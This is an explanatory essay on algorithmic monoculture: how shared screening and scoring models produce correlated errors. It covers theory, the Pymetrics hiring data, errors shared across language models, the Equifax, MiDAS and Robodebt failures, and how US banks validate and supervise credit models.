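These dangers all involve a model making mistakes that separate decision-makers might have avoided, and the worst involve an unusual failure. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it works normally and is more accurate than each person it replaces.

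In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of the same three candidates. One candidate is excellent and the other two are ordinary. Each firm has a recruiter who ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time and last 50% of the time. Both firms can also buy the same algorithm, which ranks her first 70% of the time and last 30% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

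| A firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| It uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 35% chance of hiring her, down from 37.5% when both relied on their recruiters. If the algorithm misses her, both firms miss her, so nobody hires her 30% of the time, compared with 25% when the firms use two independent recruiters. Together, the firms would do best if only one used the algorithm, because they would then miss her only 15% of the time. But the firm with the recruiter could improve its own chances by switching to the algorithm.

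Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is more general. Take any level of accuracy for the recruiters. There is then some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, although they would hire better people on average if both kept their recruiters. The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice.
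- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan explain the first, less obvious condition with a hiring committee that has two jobs to fill. The committee ranks the candidates and hires the first. It could then hire its second choice, or meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and hire the highest-ranked person remaining. If the condition holds, a fresh ranking is better, even though the committee is no more accurate on the second day. A single organisation can therefore also do worse by relying on one ranking for all its decisions.

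The theorem covers two firms with one job each. It assumes that their recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors, and that every candidate accepts the first offer. The loss occurs only when the algorithm is somewhat, but not much, better than the recruiters. In the invented example, this means it identifies the excellent candidate between 67% and 75% of the time. If the algorithm were less accurate, the firms would not both buy it, and if it were more accurate, both would gain.

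The result also depends on the kind of errors evaluators make. In one standard model of rankings, the two conditions always hold, while in another, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better by copying its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. In one, the two firms together do about 4% worse with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved a limit on the loss for a broader version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. When every firm chooses for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination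 of choices would achieve. The proof requires that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the sources have a strong enough systematic bias, there is no limit. Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which hires can cost more than they produce, and the shared algorithm turns a positive total into a negative one.

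Firms may also not follow a ranking as mechanically as the theorem assumes. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms consider their competitors when using a shared algorithm's output. For instance, a firm might skip a candidate everyone else will want to interview.

### Arbitrary refusals at scale

The theorem is about the average quality of the people firms hire. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that rejected applicants have a separate complaint, which could be valid even if the shared algorithm were very accurate.

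Creel and Hellman begin by conceding that a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces doesn't wrong the applicants he ignores. His rule is arbitrary and serves him badly, because shoelaces have nothing to do with what he wants from an employee, but he doesn't owe it to strangers to pursue his own interests well. If he refused people because of their race, he would wrong them, but the wrong would lie in the racial discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

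An arbitrary rule becomes a more serious problem when one algorithm applies it for most employers, because the same person then loses job after job. Shutting someone out of a whole field of opportunity does serious harm and needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even serving the employers' interests may not be justification enough when the exclusion is nearly total. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises the argument that such exclusion is unfair to the people concerned even if overall accuracy is high. The people excluded may have no protected characteristic in common, so an auditor who compares groups may miss the problem.

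Creel and Hellman suggest reducing correlated error by choosing at random among models. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose there are ten such models, and only one wrongly refuses a particular applicant. If five lenders all use that one, she gets five refusals. If each lender instead picks one of the ten at random for each application, her chance of five refusals is one in 100,000. The expected number of errors across all applicants stays the same, but the correlation between lenders falls. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) similarly advises developers to choose arbitrarily, rather than follow convention, when they have no particular reason to prefer one design.

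Using different models may not help if they were all trained on the same records. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but creditworthy group, and five lenders each train a model on the same 1,000 past applications. There is a 37% chance that the records contain nobody from the group, in which case all five models may reject its members. If each lender had its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five sets lacked the group would be only about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can fix the problem. Retraining on the same records with different random settings can help when those settings caused the mistake, but it can't supply information missing from the records.

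Raghavan has since become one of the main critics of the case against shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that if firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, the same number of people will get one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the first firm's runner-up may be the best candidate left for the second. Separate algorithms can also shut people out. If each firm has one job and each firm's algorithm ranks a different person first, someone whom every algorithm ranks second won't be hired.

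This reply works well for jobs but less well for other decisions. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending, arguing that creditors have roughly a fixed amount to lend. But a lender can buy government bonds instead, so a wrongful refusal doesn't necessarily lead to a loan for somebody else. A benefits agency has no fixed number of awards, so if it wrongly refuses a disabled person, nobody else receives her payment.

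Hedden and Raghavan also answer the argument that using different algorithms gives more people a chance. Suppose fairness required giving one candidate a 90% chance of a job and her less qualified rival 10%. Giving the job to the better-qualified candidate comes closer to those odds than tossing a coin does. But this holds only if the algorithm ranks the two correctly. If it gives the rival the job instead, the coin would have been fairer, and Creel and Hellman are worried about such mistakes.

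A shared algorithm need not reject the same people year after year, because a reasonable one would take account of new qualifications and recent work. Firms that use different algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still doesn't get a job.

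Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms together contain more information than one, which can make decisions more accurate. They propose combining them into a single algorithm that averages their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat worse. Computer models can be combined this way if their owners cooperate, but combining the judgments of a thousand underwriters would mean asking all of them about every application, which would defeat the purpose of using a model.

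The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a system may never discover it has underrated an option if it keeps choosing what already looks best. In their simulations, separate algorithms were better than an ordinary shared one at finding the best options over time, because each made its own early mistakes. The lender whose model refuses every seasonal worker has a severe form of this problem, because it never sees one repay. If other lenders use different models, some will probably approve a few seasonal workers and find out whether they repay. If all lenders use the same model, none of them will get the evidence needed to correct it.

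### People make correlated errors too

According to the announcement for Creel's talk at MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), "human mistakes are typically heterogenous". The case for having many human decision-makers depends on how true this is.

Hedden and Raghavan think that critics of shared algorithms overstate the risk from correlated error, because human errors are correlated too. Managers at different firms tend to overestimate attractive candidates and underestimate those with a foreign accent, since they grew up in the same culture and read the same résumés. A person with a strong accent may be rejected by many employers who have never heard of each other, much as if they had all bought the same software.

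People can also make the same mistakes without sharing any prejudice or training, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. An applicant with an unusual work history may similarly confuse every underwriter.

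But people are far from perfect agreement. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to figures in Arbuzov, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Such disagreement makes decisions less consistent, but it also gives a good paper a real second chance elsewhere.

Faults shared by many people change the comparison in the lender's example. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that head office sends out a badly mistaken manual, which causes the underwriters to get 40% of their decisions wrong. Their average rises from 50,000 errors to 53,500. The model would then make fewer errors than the underwriters on average as long as its own yearly chance of such a fault was below about 3.8%, compared with 2.8% if the underwriters had no shared fault.

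A uniform error can also be easier to notice and undo. Hedden and Raghavan note that when every firm uses one algorithm, an investigator can trace discriminatory results directly to its ranking, whereas when firms use many, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. Even a small sample of files would usually reveal a model that gets 40% of its decisions wrong, so regular checks could stop most faults of that size long before the year ended. The fault most likely to last all year is one that reviewers can't see in the files, such as wrong predictions about who will repay in a recession.

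## What has happened when many decisions depended on one system?

An employer normally sees only its own applicants, so it can't tell whether the people it rejects are also being rejected everywhere else, but a company that screens applicants for many employers can. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of one such company, Pymetrics, for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

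Applicants to a Pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58% of the applicants for a position. The employer makes the final choice, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at anyone the model hadn't recommended.

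Most employers had their own models, and only 42 models served more than one employer. But Pymetrics built all the models in the same way and kept each person's game results for 330 days. If someone applied to five clients within that time, up to five models judged her on the same results.

### A disparity that pooled figures hid

A selection method has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from Pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in a published analysis.

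However, US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, 82 of 772 positions (10.62%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact. These counts allow for false alarms from running hundreds of tests. If the models for those positions had recommended every group at the same rate as the most successful one, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

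Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose a supplier's model for one job recommends 80 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants, and its model for another job recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants. The first job fails the four-fifths test because the rate for Black applicants is 75% of the rate for white applicants. When the two jobs are combined, the rates are 65% for white applicants and 60% for Black applicants, so the supplier passes with a ratio of 92%.

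Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, and it paid for the outside audit of seven models that Brookings praised for its random selection. But if one position in ten has a problem, a random sample of seven models has about a 46% chance of including none of the problem ones. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says she had expected the company to be an example of best practice. She guesses that the games pick up behavior that varies with race, but says the study has no causal evidence.

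The disparities aren't proof of illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a selection method that serves a business need. The study probably missed some affected positions, because about 60% of applicants didn't give their race. People may not do much better than the system. Bommasani and colleagues cite a large experiment with fictitious résumés, by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, in which employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of jobs. The experiment and the study measure different things, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which method is fairer.

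### Rejected everywhere

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations from the models, compared with 4% of people who applied to ten.

Some people would be rejected from every application by chance. Models turned down 41.8% of applicants on average. If each decision were an independent draw at that rate, about 3% of people who applied four times would be rejected every time, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied ten times. Bommasani and colleagues used a better baseline, based on the actual rejection rate at each position. Whatever the number of applications, more people were rejected every time than this baseline predicted.

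The 4% figure has attracted attention, but it describes about 20 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and only 522 applied exactly ten times. The 10% figure is much more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

Neither figure counts mistakes. If some applicants were unsuited to every job they applied for, accurate models would also reject them everywhere more often than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they showed only that the outcomes were correlated, not that the errors were.

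### Employers who decide separately

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team treated applications as coming from one person if the name and certain other details, such as membership of a political club, matched. They then counted how many of these fictitious people got no callbacks.

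| Applications sent | Fictitious applicants | No callback at all | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Across all group sizes, the results were consistent with companies deciding independently. A fictitious applicant rejected by one company was about as likely as any other applicant to be rejected by the next. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that when applicants are rejected everywhere more often than chance would produce, this may be a feature of centralised algorithmic screening.

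That would be the natural reading if the applicants in the two datasets were alike, but they weren't.

Kline, Rose and Walters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to favor the same ones. The experiment shows that luck decides a great deal when similar résumés go to separate employers. Real applicants differ more, and recruiters reading about Pymetrics' applicants would presumably have rejected some of the same people too. Some of the 108 companies probably also used algorithms. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much human recruiters agree about real applicants.

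*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with two dermatologists on the same 656 images of skin lesions, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). The models tended to be right or wrong together, and the dermatologists did so more. But the models' results were more uniform for darker skin, while the dermatologists' showed no such difference. Two doctors are a very small sample, but the result fits Hedden and Raghavan's point that people's errors are correlated too.

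### Replaying 939 applicants

Bommasani and colleagues also asked what would have happened if people had applied for other jobs. They picked 1,000 applicants at random, and Pymetrics ran their stored game results through every applicable model. The results were usable for 939 people and 495 models, or about 465,000 decisions. At the invented lender's $40 a file, having people make that many decisions would cost about $18.6 million.

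Every applicant in the sample would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models (11%), so each was acceptable to at least some of Pymetrics' clients. Many real applicants, however, received no recommendation from the few clients they applied to.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, a more realistic simulation drew models at random from a shorter list for each applicant. The list contained the models that had evaluated other people with overlapping applications, 145 on average. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only advances an applicant to a human recruiter.

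Both sides of the argument about auditing can cite this study. No employer could run a replay like this on its recruiters, and it required the cooperation of one supplier rather than 156 employers. But the disparities appear in four years of data from a company that was already checking for bias, and outsiders found them only because Pymetrics agreed to share its records. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results may discourage other suppliers from sharing theirs.

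The replay can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screening and see how they do, which is the hiring equivalent of Monedo's random loans.

### Does buying from several suppliers help?

If employers used models from different companies, an applicant might get a fresh chance each time. How much this helps depends on what the models have in common.

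Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the same people getting bad results from every decision-maker. They trained models on German credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, but their error rates were almost identical, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in tests on photographs it made failures less uniform than training from scratch did.

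Commercial products also often fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues examined nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. On one set of recordings, three speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that some recordings may have been harder than others. Improving one system didn't solve the problem, since only about 10% of its gains were on cases that both its competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains.

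*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' errors, covering more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

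A buyer can't tell whether two models will make different mistakes just by checking that they come from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points after allowing for other factors. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

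Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. The pattern has continued in newer tests, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but correct answers were outvoted too often.

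Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real résumés and job descriptions and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% would get none. When 20 firms used different language models, around 20% got none. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but much less than independent choices would have. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates for the job.

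The results changed when each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better because they had several offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms did worst when they shared a model, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired. They did best with the latest model from each of several companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed their more similar errors.

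Shared errors also weaken the case for using one AI system as a cheap check on another's decisions. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A lender considering a second supplier or an AI reviewer can test for shared errors at little extra cost, because it already has past applications with agreed answers and only needs to count how often both systems get the same ones wrong.

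### Equifax's credit scores

Equifax is one of the three main US credit bureaus, which sell lenders information about borrowers. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. According to an order by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, CFPB (2025), Equifax had put "test code" into live use, and some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date were a year old, a payment missed three years ago would count as only two years old. The scoring formulas still worked, but some of their inputs were wrong.

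Estimates of the harm vary with what they count. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported that about 12% of scores might be affected. The CFPB reports that, by Equifax's analysis, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have been offered worse terms. Equifax said only a small number of people might have received a different decision. The class action covers about 4 million people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

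The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) reports that Equifax found the error in March, within about two weeks, and had fixed the code by 8 April. Lenders were hearing about the problem by late May, but Equifax did not confirm it publicly until August. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, senators complained that Equifax had failed to alert consumers.

Repairing the harm was easier because one known change had caused it. Equifax could recalculate the scores and compare them with those it had sold, and the *Settlement Agreement* uses that analysis to identify the affected transactions. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that compensated their customers, and dozens did so, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. In 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action, while denying liability. If everyone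 claims, each person would get about $25 before legal fees. The final hearing is set for 22 January 2027, nearly five years after the error (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which could accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and demand money without any official looking at the case. Much of the trouble arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and MiDAS spread them evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,000 in January and February, then lost her job and claimed benefits in March, MiDAS would show her earning about $460 a week throughout the quarter, including the weeks when she said she had no work.

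MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer had reason to check. If she didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS treated her silence as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds. A federal appeals court described the process in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019).

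The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in the late summer of 2015, after almost two years and a federal lawsuit. In 2017 it finished reviewing the cases from that period and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, but staff who started from the system's accusations still got about 10,000 cases wrong. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million more to settle a class action.

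### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made a very similar mistake with a scheme that the public called Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She would receive a debt notice unless she could produce old payslips to prove otherwise.

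Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves and could handle only about 20,000 a year, which limited the damage a bad method could do. A Senate committee examining the scheme in 2017 heard that the number had risen to about 20,000 a week.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the pilot began, and conceded in court that a debt based on it was unlawful. In approving a settlement in 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this, which it agreed to return along with A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Once the government had decided to issue refunds, officials could use the formula to identify the affected people and repay them in bulk, as in the Equifax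 case.

### Would an audit before use have caught these faults?

Equifax released faulty code, while Michigan and Australia chose bad rules that their computers applied as written. These three failures belong in the comparison because in each case one system made all the decisions. But none of them came from a machine-learning model that had learned the wrong thing, so they provide little evidence about how often trained models fail.

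Equifax's scoring system would probably have passed an audit in January 2022, because the fault was not introduced until March. A test at the time of the code change should have caught the fault. If Equifax had run the old and new code on the same 10,000 files, and the fault affected about 12% of scores, about 1,200 scores would have differed.

The fault in Michigan's MiDAS system should have been easy to find before the system went live. With 85% of findings wrong, a sample of 20 would contain about 17 errors. But to recognize them, an auditor would have had to ask employers what people earned each week. The files contained only quarterly wages, so an auditor who just reread them might have accepted the findings.

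The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside investigator of complaints about federal agencies, examined Australia's scheme after its launch and reported in April 2017. The Ombudsman criticised how the department treated people, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department held, and didn't settle whether averaging was lawful. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the proposal did not fit the legislation, according to the royal commission that investigated the scheme. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The software would have passed a test of whether it followed the department's policy.

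Separate systems can also share a fault without sharing any code. Michigan and Australia independently decided to spread irregular income evenly over time, and both harmed people with intermittent work. Buying from a different supplier would not have helped if the government had asked for the same rule.

A borrower whose score was 25 points too low had no way of knowing it, so she depended on Equifax to find the error. People accused under MiDAS or Robodebt often knew at once that something was wrong, but each had to fight a separate case. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual Robodebt cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and that level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so other people couldn't rely on them. The department corrected those debts and kept using averaging for everyone else.

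## How do banks supervise their models?

In 1997, sixteen years before Michigan switched on MiDAS, the regulator of US national banks told its examiners how to inspect credit-scoring models. Lenders had begun scoring applicants statistically in the 1950s, so they already had long experience of using a formula to decide applications that loan officers used to read. Banking is probably the longest-running test of whether an organisation can check a model instead of checking every person who makes the decisions.

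Banks test, approve, monitor and govern their quantitative models through a practice called model risk management. Every major US bank uses the same framework for credit underwriting, fraud detection, capital calculations and stress tests (simulations of how a bank would fare in a crisis), according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. The work continues for as long as the bank uses the model, unlike a one-time audit.

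### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 11-7 asked banks to review every model at least once a year, but the review only had to establish whether the last validation still held.

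On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), emphasises fitting the work to each bank's size, complexity and use of models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complicated models may need it too. They also dropped the yearly minimum, so a bank now decides how often to validate a model based on the model's importance, how often it changes and what data exist to test it.

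The agencies can't enforce SR 26-2 on its own. Its full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. So an examiner couldn't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but could object if the bank was making reckless loans because of an unvalidated scorecard.

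How readily examiners will object is in dispute. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include a final rule from August on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that examiners send to banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks, out of concern that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

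### The life of one credit model

In this section, the invented lender is a large bank and its model is a conventional scorecard. The agencies leave most assignments to each bank, so the middle column below shows a common arrangement, not a requirement.

| Stage | Who does it | What happens at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The manager who owns the model | Records its purpose, version, data and the loans it decides |
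| Rating | Model risk staff | Rate it as highly important, because it decides a million applications a year |
| Development tests | Developers, with advice from underwriters | Try it on applications it didn't learn from |
| Validation | Staff who didn't build it | Question the design, repeat important tests and list the model's limits |
| Approval | A senior manager or committee | Permits its use for certain loans, perhaps with conditions |
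| Outcomes analysis | Developers or validators | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones |
| Monitoring | The owner's analysts | Watch for changes in applicants, scores and arrears |
| Revalidation | Validators | Test the model again after an important change |
| Retirement | The owner | Switches it off and keeps the records |

Before listing a model, the bank has to decide what counts as one. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theory. A scorecard is clearly a model. The income averaging that caused so much harm in Michigan and Australia probably wouldn't be, since it amounts to dividing one number by another. A lender's written rule against anyone with fewer than ten months' work in the past year would also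 fall outside the guidance, even though it would exclude seasonal workers just as the faulty model does. The agencies still expect a bank's ordinary governance to cover whatever the guidance leaves out.

A model's importance, or "materiality", depends on how much business it affects and what the bank uses it for. The bank also considers how likely the model is to be wrong, which depends on its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. For an unimportant model, such as one that forecasts calls to a help desk, the bank may only need to list the model and watch whether anyone starts using it for something more important.

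Developers start with a statement of purpose, then choose data and methods to suit it. They usually test the model on past applications held back from development and on applications from a later period, because a model that did well on last year's borrowers can do badly on this year's. The agencies also want the model's future users to comment on it. For example, an experienced underwriter might ask why a fisherman with a steady yearly income scores so badly.

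Validators then check whether the model's design makes sense by asking why the developers chose its inputs and assumptions. They may also build a simpler model to see whether it performs as well. This review normally happens before anyone uses the model, but the agencies allow a bank with an urgent need to start early if it tells users about the model's limits and restricts or closely monitors its use. Validation continues after the bank approves the model, because the agencies count outcomes analysis and monitoring as parts of it.

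### Comparing predictions with what happened

Suppose the model predicted a 5% default rate for 10,000 loans, and 700 of them defaulted instead of 500. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 22, so bad luck could hardly explain an extra 200. But borrowers' defaults aren't independent in a recession, and the model may have ranked the applicants correctly while underestimating everyone's risk. The bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply an "overlay", a manual adjustment to its output, such as adding two percentage points to every predicted default rate.

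This analysis needs loans old enough to have gone bad, and it covers only applicants whom the bank accepted. Monitoring gives earlier warnings. One common measure is the population stability index, which compares the mix of applicants now with the mix when developers built the model:

index = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, and one above 0.25 means a large shift. In the earlier example, the lender advertised to small businesses, and self-employed applicants rose from 20% to 40% of the total. That would put the index for employment type at about 0.20, high enough to prompt an inquiry. The lender could see this in the month it happened, long before the model's higher error rate (6% instead of 4%) led to missed payments.

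The index would not detect a recession in which applicants look the same on paper but repay less often. It would also not detect the fault that affects seasonal workers, because the model has refused them from the start and there is no change to measure. The lender would have to find that fault in validation or by rereading refused applications.

When developers change the model, the bank decides how much of the validation to repeat. The bank also needs new analysis if somebody wants to use the car-loan model for mortgages, even if the model hasn't changed. The agencies note that an accurate model can still be very risky if people misuse it. SR 26-2 doesn't describe retiring a model, but a bank has good reason to plan for it, because other systems may still be using the old model's scores and an applicant may dispute a refusal years later.

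### Effective challenge

Both versions of the guidance center on "effective challenge". In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about changes. The experts must know enough to find a fault, be independent enough to report it, and have enough influence to get it fixed.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals lacked the last of these. Its reviewers were among its best attorneys and found real legal errors, but judges could ignore their feedback. At the lender, the weak point might be independence. If the validators report to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on making more loans, they will find it awkward to recommend delaying a model that approves more people.

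SR 11-7 called for validators who generally had neither built nor used the model. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its departments. That should help a bank whose few statisticians can't avoid working together. But it may also make it easier for a bank to accept a lenient review by the developer's colleague, which an examiner would struggle to distinguish from a rigorous one without redoing some of the work.

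Internal auditors also check whether the bank's procedures are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but they don't repeat the validation. Government examiners may then inspect the whole process. So banks still supervise people, but mostly developers and validators, who are far fewer than the underwriters they used to supervise. A single careless developer or validator can affect a million decisions.

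### Faults that several models share

The agencies warn that "even with sound modeling practices and rigorous validation, material model risk can remain." They advise users to learn a model's limits, keep monitoring it and consult other information alongside its output.

Validators usually examine models one at a time, so the agencies also ask banks to assess "aggregate" risk. This is the risk from models that depend on each other or share assumptions, data or methods, so that one cause can make several of them wrong at once.

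Suppose the lender has separate models for credit cards, car loans and mortgages, and each has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults were independent, all three would fail together about once in 125,000 years. But if all three use the same unemployment forecast, and that forecast is badly wrong one year in a hundred, they would fail together about once a century. Three validators could each do good work and still miss this, because each might reasonably accept the forecast as the bank's official view. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many mortgage models shared the assumption that house prices wouldn't fall sharply across the whole United States at once.

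A bank can look for shared causes by recording in its inventory which data and assumptions each model uses. It can then list every model that depends on the unemployment forecast and test what happens to all of them if unemployment doubles. This is far easier with models than with underwriters, who couldn't list all the beliefs they have in common.

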